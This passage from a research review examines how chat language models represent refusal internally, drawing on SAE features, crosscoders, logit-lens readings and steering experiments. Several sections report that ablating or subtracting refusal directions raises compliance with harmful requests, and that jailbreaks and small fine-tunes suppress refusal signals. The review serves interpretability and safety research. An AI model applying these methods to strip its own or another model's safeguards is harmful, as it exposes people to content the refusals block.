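None of these comparisons separates declining from apologising. For that, a researcher would have to compare apologetic refusals with plain ones.

### How features get their names

Researchers usually name a feature by summarizing the texts on which it is most active. Joad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 prompts that activated each latent most, with the strongest tokens in brackets, and asked it to label the latent. GPT-4 then sorted the labelled latents into at most four groups and refined each label to fit its group.

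The labels depended heavily on which prompts were available. Latent 7137 was labelled "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data, "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on requests the model was unable to fulfil. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent's meaning depends on context. A simpler possible explanation is that the latent is active whenever the model is about to decline. It could then get all three labels, because if every prompt in the pool is about crime, the top 20 will be too.

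Yeo and colleagues warn that automatic explanations can be unfaithful, and preferred to classify features by what happened when they intervened.

Researchers can also name a feature by the words it promotes. They pass its direction through the model's output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and look at the highest-scoring ones. For Kazei's opener feature, these are versions of "as", including the Chinese word for it. Another feature, 14034, promotes words like "Sorry" and "Oops", so Kazei describes it as the apology register. It was active on 97% of refusals and appeared in the top twenty of all three rankings.

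By those measures it is a strong candidate for an apology feature, but the evidence so far from the model's replies is against that label. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals in this experiment nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and none contained the apology vocabulary. Kazei also pushed the state along the feature's direction, at strengths that were enough for the opener feature to completely determine the first token, but no reply began with "Sorry" or "Oops". The feature may represent a deferential tone, or something that would accompany an apology in other models.

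A researcher can test a label before any intervention by measuring the feature's activity on text that separates the possible meanings.

| Text | If it represents apology | If it represents refusal | If it represents apologetic refusal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with an apology | Active | Active | Active |
| Refusal without an apology | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Apology followed by an answer | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
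| Answer without an apology | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

The usual comparison of refusals with answers often uses only the first and last rows, where all three meanings predict the same result. The meanings predict different results in the middle rows, so a good match there would support the feature's name.

### What a dictionary can miss

An SAE learns features from the text run through the model, so the choice of text affects which features it learns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a preliminary study posted on a research forum. They trained two SAEs with the same settings, 32,768 features each, on 400 million tokens of different text. One got the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other got real conversations between users and chatbots.

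To see how well each SAE captured the refusal direction, they ran 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through the model, reconstructed the internal states with each SAE and recomputed the difference of means. The direction from the chat SAE was much closer to the original. A single feature from the chat SAE also approximated the refusal direction better than 32 features from the Pile SAE combined.

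The best-matching features also differed in what they responded to. In the chat SAE, the feature was active mainly on the template tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. In the Pile SAE, it was active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains plenty of harmful content but few harmful instructions, so an SAE trained on it is unlikely to learn a feature for those instructions. Someone using only the Pile SAE might conclude that refusal depends on a feature for harm, just because that SAE lacks a more specific one.

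Standard quality scores gave little warning of this. The most common score is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average state)

On chat text, the chat SAE scored 81% and the Pile SAE 75%, a modest gap compared with the one on the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model. One trained with chat text did better than a chat-model SAE trained with the Pile, so the text mattered more than the model. They tested only one very small model with one SAE per dataset, and the result may not hold for larger dictionaries. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the Qwen3 SAEs that He and colleagues trained on the chat models using educational web pages.

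Reconstruction error also limits what a search over features can find. Kazei's dictionary explained only half of the variance in the states it was used on, so no search over its features could cover the other half. Kazei found no feature that marked wrong answers in the way the opener feature marked refusals, but notes that a signal can exist in the model without having a feature in the dictionary. Explained variance may also miss information that the model uses. When He and colleagues allowed about 160 active features per token instead of 80, explained variance hardly changed, but the model generally predicted text better from the reconstructed states.

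A dictionary can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, such as separate features for refusing requests about weapons, fraud and hate speech. This is called feature splitting. Suppose a single refusal feature would be active on 45 of 50 refused prompts but has split into three, each active on a different 15. Each then gets a Δ of at most 0.3 and ranks far below an unsplit apology feature with a Δ of 0.8. Ablating any one of the three would also leave most refusals in place.

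A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a general refusal feature might not activate on bomb requests because a weapons feature activates instead. A researcher who saw this gap could wrongly conclude that the general feature doesn't represent refusal. Larger dictionaries can make both splitting and absorption worse. He et al. found that their 65,000-item dictionaries for attention outputs recovered the model's performance less reliably than their 16,000-item ones, and suggested splitting and absorption as possible reasons.

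### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Since chat training teaches models to refuse, it would help to know which features that training added. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once, and researchers have also used it to study political censorship. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied it to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at a middle layer. Each feature j has a single activation f_j for both models but a separate direction in each:

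base state ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + constant

chat state ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + … + constant

If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Writing B and C for the lengths of the base and chat directions, the standard test is

Δ_norm = ½ × (1 + (C − B) / max(C, B))

The value is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if its value is above 0.9 and shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6.

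The original crosscoder design keeps activations sparse with an L1 penalty of f_j × (B + C) on each feature. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can produce chat-only features for concepts the base model also has.

One artefact, complete shrinkage, can make a feature look chat-only when the base model also has it. As a made-up example, suppose f is fixed at 1, the chat state contains one unit of "apology" and the base state contains 0.2 units. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of length, the crosscoder minimises (a − b)² + 0.5b for each model, where a is the true amount and b is the direction's length. The minimum is at b = a − 0.25, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.75 and the base direction gets zero, so apology looks chat-only although the base model has a fifth as much of it as the chat model. The base model's 0.2 units end up in the reconstruction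 error.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the base model's version of a concept is in different features. A shared feature active at strength f, with both directions of length one, adds 2f to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only twin, each active at strength f, also add 2f and reconstruct both states equally well, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with identical directions, as this account predicts.

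To detect false cases, they calculated how much of each chat-only feature's chat direction best fitted the base model's states and how much best fitted the chat model's, then divided the first amount by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed the test. Those most affected by these artefacts were also harder to interpret.

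Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and has no penalty on length. Twin features use two of these limited activations, so training favors merging them. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

Several of these concern refusal. Feature 70149 is active on requests for harmful instructions. Feature 20384 responds to unethical content based on stereotypes; it was strongly active when a user wrote that they disliked French people and inactive on a question about building a bomb. Other features respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings ("When were you scared?"). The refusal features that Minder and colleagues illustrate are tied to kinds of request and not to apologetic wording, so they seem more closely related to how the model judges a request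 than to how it phrases its reply.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, which fits the practice of looking for the decision to refuse there. To test the features' causal effect, Minder and colleagues added chat-specific features to the base model's state and let the chat model finish the computation. Over the second to tenth tokens of the reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half. The test used ordinary chat requests and left out the reply's first token, so it is evidence that the features affect chat behaviour in general, but not that any of them causes refusals.

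A chat-only feature may not be new, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model now activates in different places. For example, feature 70149 could be a harm feature from the base model that now activates at the end of requests. An apology feature that works the same way in both models would count as shared, and Minder and colleagues left shared features largely unexplored.

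## Where apology and refusal features sit in the network

A feature in a language model can only influence later layers, both at its own token and, through attention, at the tokens that follow. Its location therefore limits its role in a refusal. If the computation up to the last template token already leads the model to refuse, an apology feature that activates only after the reply begins can't have started the refusal, though it might help sustain it.

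### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the template tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues compared two token positions in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. One is the last token of the user's instruction, and the other is the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. The model can draw on the whole request at both positions.

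The researchers first deleted the template tokens after the request, so the model had to reply straight after the user's last word. Refusal rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, fell in all three models.

| Model | With the template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models may not form a refusal until they have read those tokens. But models normally see the template tokens throughout chat training, so they never learned to refuse prompts without them and might refuse less for that reason alone. Zhao and colleagues also counted refusals by matching a list of phrases, which may have missed some refusals if the unusual prompt changed their wording. All three models still refused most of the requests, so a refusal can evidently form without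 the template tokens.

Their next experiment left the template intact. At each layer, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered, which gave two centres. They then scored the state h of other prompts by

s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of answered harmless)

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the refused harmful requests. To separate harm from refusal, the analysis used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last instruction token, the average score was generally positive for the answered harmful requests and negative for the refused harmless ones, so the states separated mainly by harm. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the states separated mainly by refusal. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but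 only in later layers in Llama 2.

These scores show which difference dominates at each position, but they don't show what other information is present. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a study of how random sampling weakens refusals, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise ten categories of harm from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's state at the last prompt token, using only harmful prompts. The average AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.903 at the first layer and reached 0.937 at layer 22. The kind of harm is therefore still readable at the position where Zhao and colleagues found states sorted by refusal. This may partly explain why Joad and colleagues, who read the state there, found that the usual refusal direction largely contrasts harmful with benign requests.

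### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction at each position. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the same difference between refused and accepted requests at the last template token. The two are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. It refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction added at layer 9, and all of them with the refusal direction added at layer 11. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

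Both directions produce refusals on ordinary requests, so steering on those requests can't show what each direction represents. The researchers therefore designed a prompt where the two should have opposite effects. The model reads a request, then a question asking whether that request could cause harm, and has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Adding a direction that makes the model treat the request as more harmful should produce "Certainly", while adding one that only favours declining should leave the answer at "No".

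| Request | Change to the internal state | Answer in Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract the refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Does not shift to "No" |

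They report similar results for the other models and for other versions of the question.

I think the result for the harmfulness direction is the more convincing of the two. The same vector leads to a refusal after one prompt and to "Certainly" after another, so it must change something the model uses to work out its answer in both cases, rather than simply promoting refusal words.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" in this test is an answer to a question, not a refusal. A direction that only favoured negative words over affirmative ones would produce the same pattern, including the wrong "Certainly" for harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the direction mainly encodes surface-level refusal signals. It probably affects more than word choice, though, since ablating the similar direction that Arditi and colleagues found led to unsafe content.

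Harm and refusal scores can also change separately when nobody steers the model. Zhao and colleagues measured the score s on successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request. They averaged it over all layers, using the instruction token for harm and the template token for refusal. Adversarial suffixes (optimised strings of extra tokens) and jailbreak templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score as well. They also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, while the harm score for those requests hardly changed. A harm signal is evidently not always sufficient for a refusal.

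### When "sorry" becomes the likeliest word

Depth is the other part of a feature's location. Normally only the last layer's vector gets converted into scores for the vocabulary, but researchers can apply the same conversion to the vector at any layer ℓ. This is called the logit lens:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(x at layer ℓ)

Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The highest-scoring token would be the model's top prediction if the remaining layers added nothing.

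Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, or blocks, numbered from 0. The refused requests came from JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. All 17 replies began "I'm sorry, but I", which makes "sorry" the third token. The model openly declined at the seventh token, with "cannot" or the first part of "can't" or "don't". "Sorry" never ranked first before block 22. It ranked first in 14 replies at that block and had reached first place in all 17 by block 23. The declining word ranked first in none of the replies at block 18 and in 10 at block 22.

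The result at around block 22 shows only when particular words become the leading predictions in replies that the model has already written. Howard and colleagues warn that it does not identify a causal decision point for refusal. The model has already written "I'm" when it predicts "sorry", and it begins nearly all its refusals with "I'm" (87 of 91 on the harmful JailbreakBench prompts), so the refusal was probably under way several tokens earlier. In each of seven models, Howard and colleagues could also predict refusals from the last prompt token, before the reply began, with an AUROC of at least 0.992. That classifier may have relied partly on how harmful the request was, so it doesn't show where the decision occurs either.

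The logit lens can also miss information. A middle layer might represent a coming apology in a form that later layers convert into the word "sorry", and the lens would not show it before then. A low rank for "sorry" at block 18 is therefore weak evidence that the block holds no information about the apology.

Howard and colleagues also followed two refusal-related SAE features, one at block 19 and one at block 27, the last block. They had chosen features that were more active at the end of the prompt when the reply went on to match their refusal phrases. They then sampled replies at a high temperature, which makes token choice more random, so that some replies opened with different refusal wording from usual.

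| Feature | Active when the reply repeats the usual opening | Active when it uses other refusal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Block 19 | 34.7% of the first four tokens | 24.8% |
| Block 27 | 56.1% of the first four tokens | 26.3% |

Both columns cover replies that still matched a known refusal opening. When only the wording changed, the feature in the last block lost about half of its activity, while the one at block 19 lost less than a third. This fits the idea that late features depend more on wording, but the comparison covers only one feature per layer in one model, and the researchers didn't intervene on either feature.

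### Three layers of Gemma 2 9B

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, intervened at different depths in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on ordinary questions, then ablated the top 250 at layer 9, 20 or 31. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies from 0 to 5 for compliance and classified each as a refusal, a deflection or neither. Before ablation, Gemma refused all 20 harmful prompts.

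| Layer | What the top features were about | Refusals / deflections / neither after ablation | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Step-by-step guides, DIY, chemical reactions | 95% / 5% / 0% | +0.05 |
| 20 | Mixed; 3 of the top 15 directly concerned harm | 70% / 5% / 25% | +0.85 |
| 31 | Apologies and regret, safety warnings, calls for help | 75% / 15% / 10% | +0.75 |

The labels suggest a progression from the content of the request to the language of the refusal. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated the late features, the model also replaced first-person refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" with third-person warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". They conclude that the late features control both whether the model refuses and what form the refusal takes.

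The 250 features that the researchers ablated when refusals turned into warnings thus included apology features. Compliance also rose, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 1.50, but the experiment can't show whether the apology features contributed to the increase. Ablating them alone might only have removed the apologies. Each prompt accounts for five percentage points, so refusal rates of 70% and 75% differ by one reply.

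These results also cover only three of the model's 42 layers, so the effect on compliance could have first appeared anywhere between layers 10 and 20. Gemma Scope offers SAEs trained on this chat model at all three layers, which is probably why they were chosen. Changes outside the late layers can also affect wording, since Khindkar and Povarova changed the vocabulary of refusals by adding a direction at layer 20.

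The same ablations were run on questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. Without ablation, the model refused most of these and deflected about a third. Ablating the features for this category raised compliance by 0.35 at layer 9 and by 0.20 at each of the other two layers, though the interval at layer 20 included zero. Part of the effect was a shift from refusal to deflection. At layer 20, refusals fell from 65% to 40% of replies, while deflections rose from 35% to 50%.

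Khindkar and Povarova considered whether Gemma has a separate refusal mechanism for each category or two detectors that feed one shared mechanism. They favour separate mechanisms because the two sets of features have effects at different depths. But at layer 31, ablating the features for harmful prompts also raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35), compared with 0.05 at layer 20. Separate effects in the middle of the network and a shared effect near the end are roughly what we'd expect if two detectors fed a shared mechanism. I don't think 20 prompts per category are enough to settle the question.

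### Knowledge and safety refusals on matched prompts

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked a similar question about knowledge refusals and safety refusals. Researchers usually study these with unrelated prompts, so any difference between them might come from the topic. Son and colleagues instead built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and nearly the same wording. One of their examples asks for a phone number:

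| | Prompt the model should refuse | Control it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The number of a character in an invented novel | The number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | The number of a named person in the user's building | The number of the building's management office |

The study tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a copy of each given further training, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. The copies were meant to reduce the influence of the models' undisclosed training histories. The study kept a set of prompts only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls, so the data contain no borderline cases.

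#### The shared direction

Son and colleagues read the state at the last prompt token and computed an average shift for each type of refusal:

d_K = mean(x on knowledge refusals − x on their controls)

d_S = mean(x on safety refusals − x on their controls)

The cosine similarity between the two shifts peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models, at a layer between a quarter and half of the way through the network. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. These similarities are far higher than two unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions.

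Son and colleagues then split each shift into a part along a common direction, halfway between the two, and a remainder specific to that type. For shifts of length one, the common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, which they take as a sign that most of each shift is shared. The split is a convenient way to describe the overlap, but it adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity c, because the length of the common part is √((1 + c) / 2). For c = 0.70 this is 0.92, and even two perpendicular directions, with nothing in common, would get 0.71.

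Linear classifiers provide better support. One that separated all refusal prompts from all controls had an AUC about 0.45 higher than the same classifier trained on shuffled labels. A classifier that separated knowledge refusals from safety refusals had an AUC only about 0.11 higher than its shuffled-label version.

However, refusal may not account for everything the two shifts share. For both types, Son and colleagues told the model that wrote the controls to prefer public institutions and official sources. In the phone number example, both refusal prompts are about an individual and both controls are about an organisation, so part of the shared shift could come from that difference.

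They also concluded that the shared sentence templates couldn't explain the similarity between the two types of refusal, because the states for the two controls were even more alike than the states for the two refusals (0.938 compared with 0.898 in Llama 3). But we'd expect that result if the templates were making the states similar. Subtracting the controls protects better against this problem, because it removes whatever a refusal prompt has in common with its own control.

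#### Asymmetric transfer

If both types of refusal worked the same way, a classifier trained on one should also work on the other. Son and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish one type of refusal prompt from its controls, then tested each classifier on both types. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Accuracy on knowledge prompts | Accuracy on safety prompts |
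|---|---|---|
| Knowledge prompts | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety prompts | 80–86% | 82–86% |

The safety classifier did about as well on knowledge prompts as on safety prompts, while the knowledge classifier did little better than chance on safety prompts. This asymmetry was already present in early layers, and it held when the researchers reversed the order of the extra training and when they tested 125 further sets based on XSTest.

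Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, and knowledge refusals more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge classifier learned an easier cue. The knowledge prompts mention things that don't exist, so a classifier could reach 95% accuracy by detecting unfamiliar names without using the refusal signal. It would then fail on safety prompts even if both types of refusal relied equally on a shared mechanism. Accuracy also depends on the classifier's cut-off, and a cut-off that works well for one type of refusal may work badly for the other.

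#### Late specialisation

To find where the two types separate, Son and colleagues took the part of the last layer's knowledge shift that the safety shift doesn't share, and measured how far both shifts extended in that direction at each of the other layers. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the network. In the last few layers, the measurement became positive for the knowledge shift and negative for the safety shift.

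Some of this pattern follows from the method. The common direction lies exactly halfway between the two shifts, so their remainders always point in opposite directions, and at the last layer the two curves must end up on opposite sides of zero. The measurement also uses the shifts at their full length, and vectors in the residual stream tend to grow as layers add to them, which would make any separation look larger near the end. Son and colleagues repeated the analysis with reference directions from other layers and still found the separation concentrated late. The result therefore doesn't depend on choosing the last layer as the reference, though vector growth could still exaggerate it.

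The logit lens shows which words the directions promote or suppress in the last layer. In the further-trained Llama model, the direction common to knowledge and safety refusals promotes "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two types promotes other words, including some vocabulary for the reason for refusing. Examples are "Based" and "presently" for knowledge refusals, and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals.

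#### Steering the stated reason

Son and colleagues also added the directions to the state while the further-trained models processed control prompts. Refusal rates rose strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma. Adding random directions did not have this effect. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases that included "I'm sorry", which may inflate the rates because the common direction promotes "sorry", at least in the last layer.

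The researchers added the knowledge part and the safety part separately on one matched pair of refusal prompts to test whether they affect the model's stated reason for refusing. Adding the knowledge part produced a reply with more about uncertainty or missing information, and adding the safety part produced one with more about safety. Because they show only this pair and give no counts, the example doesn't establish how reliably the directions have these effects.

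### Whether models commit first and choose a reason later

Son and colleagues conclude from these results that refusal is a "commit-then-specify" process, in which a shared mechanism commits the model to refusing and features in later layers then specify whether the reason is a lack of knowledge or a rule. If they are right, an apology could follow from the shared commitment, whatever the reason for the refusal.

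The evidence for a shared component is fairly good. The two shifts overlap in every model tested, and adding either one raises refusal rates. The overlap is greatest in the first half of the network. In Qwen2.5 7B, that is well before "sorry" becomes the leading prediction at blocks 22 and 23, so the overlap probably doesn't just reflect the prediction of that word. The comparison is inexact, though, because Son and colleagues read the last prompt token, while Howard and colleagues read positions inside the reply.

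The size of the overlap depends on what one compares. In Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues found a peak similarity of 0.71 between knowledge and safety refusals. Khindkar and Povarova found only 0.25 at layer 20 of the same model, between a direction for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. They didn't match their prompts by topic, and they fitted each direction with a linear classifier on just ten prompts per category, so the lower value may partly reflect noise and subject matter. Questions about the model may also share less with safety refusals than knowledge refusals do.

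I'm less convinced by the order of events. Several of Son and colleagues' own results suggest that information about the grounds is present early:

- The asymmetry between the classifiers appears in early layers.
- At the layer where the two shifts are most alike, each still has a specific part with a length of 0.32 to 0.39.
- They added the directions that changed the stated reason at that same layer, in the first half of the network, so the model could use the information from there.

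Their analysis of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, also fits poorly with an early commitment. In the further-trained Llama and Qwen models, the heads that contributed most to the common direction were concentrated in the last fifth of the network, but in Gemma they were in the early and middle layers.

Zhao and colleagues' results on token position raise a similar difficulty. The harm in a request can already be detected at the end of the instruction, before the template tokens where refusal comes to dominate. So for safety refusals, at least, the model represents the reason for refusing before the refusal itself. The later computation may only select the words for that reason. This narrower claim fits the late apology features in Gemma and the vocabulary that Son and colleagues found in the last layer.

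It is also unclear whether refusal is decided at a single layer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions about hazardous knowledge in open or multiple-choice form. They tracked the probability of a refusal opener, usually "I", using a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. On open questions that the models tended to refuse, this probability rose gradually, from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama 3.1 8B and from about layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen3-8B. When the prompt required a single-letter answer, the probability stayed near zero and the models almost never refused, even on questions they often refused in open form.

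The gradual rise suggests that no single layer determines whether the model refuses and leaves only the wording to later layers. But the curves are averages over many questions, so they would also rise gradually if one layer determined the refusal on each question and that layer varied between questions. Epifantsev and colleagues also measured an opener, so they may have measured the wording of a refusal that earlier layers had already determined.

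Testing the order directly would require removing each component and reading the full replies. If Son and colleagues are right, removing the common component in the first half of the network should turn refusals of both types into answers. Removing the specific component in the last layers should leave the refusals but change or blur their stated reasons. Son and colleagues disabled attention heads, but they measured the effect on the internal directions, not on what the models wrote.

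## Testing whether features cause safety refusals

In several studies, researchers have suppressed or amplified SAE features in chat models and then graded the full replies. Whether a change in the replies is evidence about the cause of a refusal depends on how they chose the features, what they compared them with, how much they changed them and how they graded the replies.

### What a sound test needs

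A search over thousands of features will find some that seem to cause refusals only by chance. Suppose that ablating any feature stops 10% of refusals at random, and that a researcher tests 1,000 features, one at a time, on the same 20 harmful prompts. For about 11 of the features, ablation would stop six or more of the 20 refusals. On new prompts, ablating any one of those 11 would stop only about 10%. So the researcher has to choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another.

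The test also needs a control set of random features that change the internal state by about as much as the chosen features do, not just match them in number. If ablation removes two features with activations of 20 and 15 and perpendicular directions of length one, the state moves by √(20² + 15²) = 25. Removing two such features with activations of 1 moves it by only 1.4. Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero or multiplying it by a constant changes nothing. If the control consists mostly of inactive features, almost any set of active features will seem to have an unusually large effect.

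Researchers need to test features at several strengths, because amplifying them too little has no effect and amplifying them too much makes the text incoherent. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) amplified a set of refusal-related features in Gemma 2 2B and asked the model about the benefits of meditation. At the lowest strength, it called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice". At a higher strength, it refused, claiming that meditation is illegal. At a still higher strength, its reply began "Imagine I'm wrong. I'm not", which is neither a refusal nor an answer. Testing only one of these strengths would have been misleading. Researchers should also report the strength at which the text stops making sense.

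Broken text also makes replies harder to classify. Yeo and colleagues found that a missing refusal phrase is poor evidence that a model has complied. In their examples, one reply just repeats the word "the", and another answers a request about an illegal business with ordinary advice on starting a company from home. Llama Guard often flagged nonsense as unsafe, so they used the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether the reply does what the harmful request asked. This prevents replies from being wrongly counted as compliance but, as in Foo and Lee's experiment, the classifier doesn't distinguish an intact refusal from a harmless deflection or gibberish, so a test of what causes refusals needs labels that separate them.

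### Topic features upstream of the refusal direction

If a direction in the middle of the network controls refusal, something earlier has to set how far the state extends along it. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for that something in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, in a short preliminary study. They measured how far the state at the last template token extends along the refusal direction r, and took the slope of that quantity with respect to the state at an earlier layer:

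m = x(later layer, last token) · r

g = slope of m with respect to x(earlier layer)

score of a feature = sum of g · d over all tokens of the prompt

Here d is the feature's direction. A high score predicts that a little more of the feature early on would push the later state towards refusal. The slope is only reliable for small changes, so they checked the top features by steering. They added each feature at the prompt tokens but not while the model wrote its reply, so it could affect the reply only through how the model had processed the request.

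The experiment used three requests that the model normally answers. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the highest-scoring features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, and adding any of these made the model refuse. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, a feature for scams made the model decline to explain how to scam people, even though the question wasn't about scams. The lowest-scoring features for the hugging prompt concerned social gestures, farewells and greetings, so the method also identified friendlier interpretations of the request. Random features had a smaller effect on m.

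The refusals usually mentioned the topic the researchers had added. A stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a refusal, as a reader commenting on *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* pointed out. The steering result doesn't depend on that reason, because the model answered without the added feature and refused with it.

Only one of the nine replies printed for steered topic features opens with an apology. It came from the sexual content feature. Most of the others begin with some form of "I cannot". Nine replies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the same kind of intervention can produce refusals with or without "I'm sorry".

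Lee, Breck and Arditi caution that they wrote the three prompts by hand to be close to the border between refusal and compliance, so the results don't represent prompts in general. They also chose the early layer arbitrarily. A topic feature can be enough to make the model refuse a borderline request, but the results don't show whether topic features are necessary for refusals of plainly harmful requests, because the model normally answers all three prompts.

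### Suppressing harm features weakens refusal features

Yeo and colleagues worked on plainly harmful requests and asked whether features for harm act on refusal directly or by way of other features. They treated the features that appeared on their shortlists for all seven categories of harm as refusal features, and the remaining ones, tied to particular categories, as harm features. They then pushed the harm features below zero and measured how much the refusal features weakened at the template tokens:

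suppression = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

A fall from 10 to 5 gives 0.5, or 50%. They also measured the drop in the probability that the reply begins with "I". As a control, they did the same with a random set of features 100 times larger than the harm set.

| Effect, averaged over seven categories | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal features, from harm features | 48% | 51% |
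| Suppression of refusal features, from random features | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of "I", from harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in the probability of "I", from random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The large random set partly makes up for the many random features that would have been inactive. In Gemma, the gap is wide enough that the details of the control hardly matter. In Llama, the random features produced more than a third of the effect on the refusal features, so some of the 51% may come from disturbing the model in general.

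In a second experiment, Yeo and colleagues suppressed either the harm features or the refusal features while holding the other set at its original values, and had the HarmBench classifier judge the replies. In every category, suppressing the refusal features made the models comply much more often than suppressing the harm features did. In Llama, suppressing only the harm features had little effect on refusals, as we'd expect if they work mostly through the refusal features, which were held fixed. Suppressing only the harm features had more effect in Gemma, where Yeo and colleagues think they may also influence refusal directly.

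This selection method doesn't remove features for harm in general, so the refusal set may still contain some. One of the four Llama refusal features whose labels appear in the paper is about violence and the consequences of conflict. Part of the effect in the table could therefore be features for particular kinds of harm affecting features for harm in general, rather than affecting a refusal decision.

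#### Whether the refusal features concern apology

None of those four Llama labels mentions apology or regret. The other three concern safety and expertise, suitability for a use, and advertising and regulation. Yeo and colleagues say several of the refusal features seem to involve expressing caution or requiring approval. They give labels for only some of the features in each model, so an apology feature could still be among the rest. It's unlikely to matter much in Llama, though, because Li and colleagues found no apologies in the refusals of the Llama 3.1 models they tested. Even a label that mentioned apology wouldn't prove that the feature produces apologies, since Kazei's apology feature produced none.

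#### How far the results generalise

Yeo and colleagues compared search methods using the same prompts to choose features and to test them, which falls short of the standard above. Somewhat reassuringly, more than 60% of the refusal features turned up again when the team searched with a different set of harmful prompts.

That collection contains harmful requests rewritten to look harmless. For each one, they had GPT-4o write a plainly harmful version. They kept the pairs where the model refused the plainly harmful version and compared the activations on the two versions.

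| How much weaker the features were on the disguised version | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
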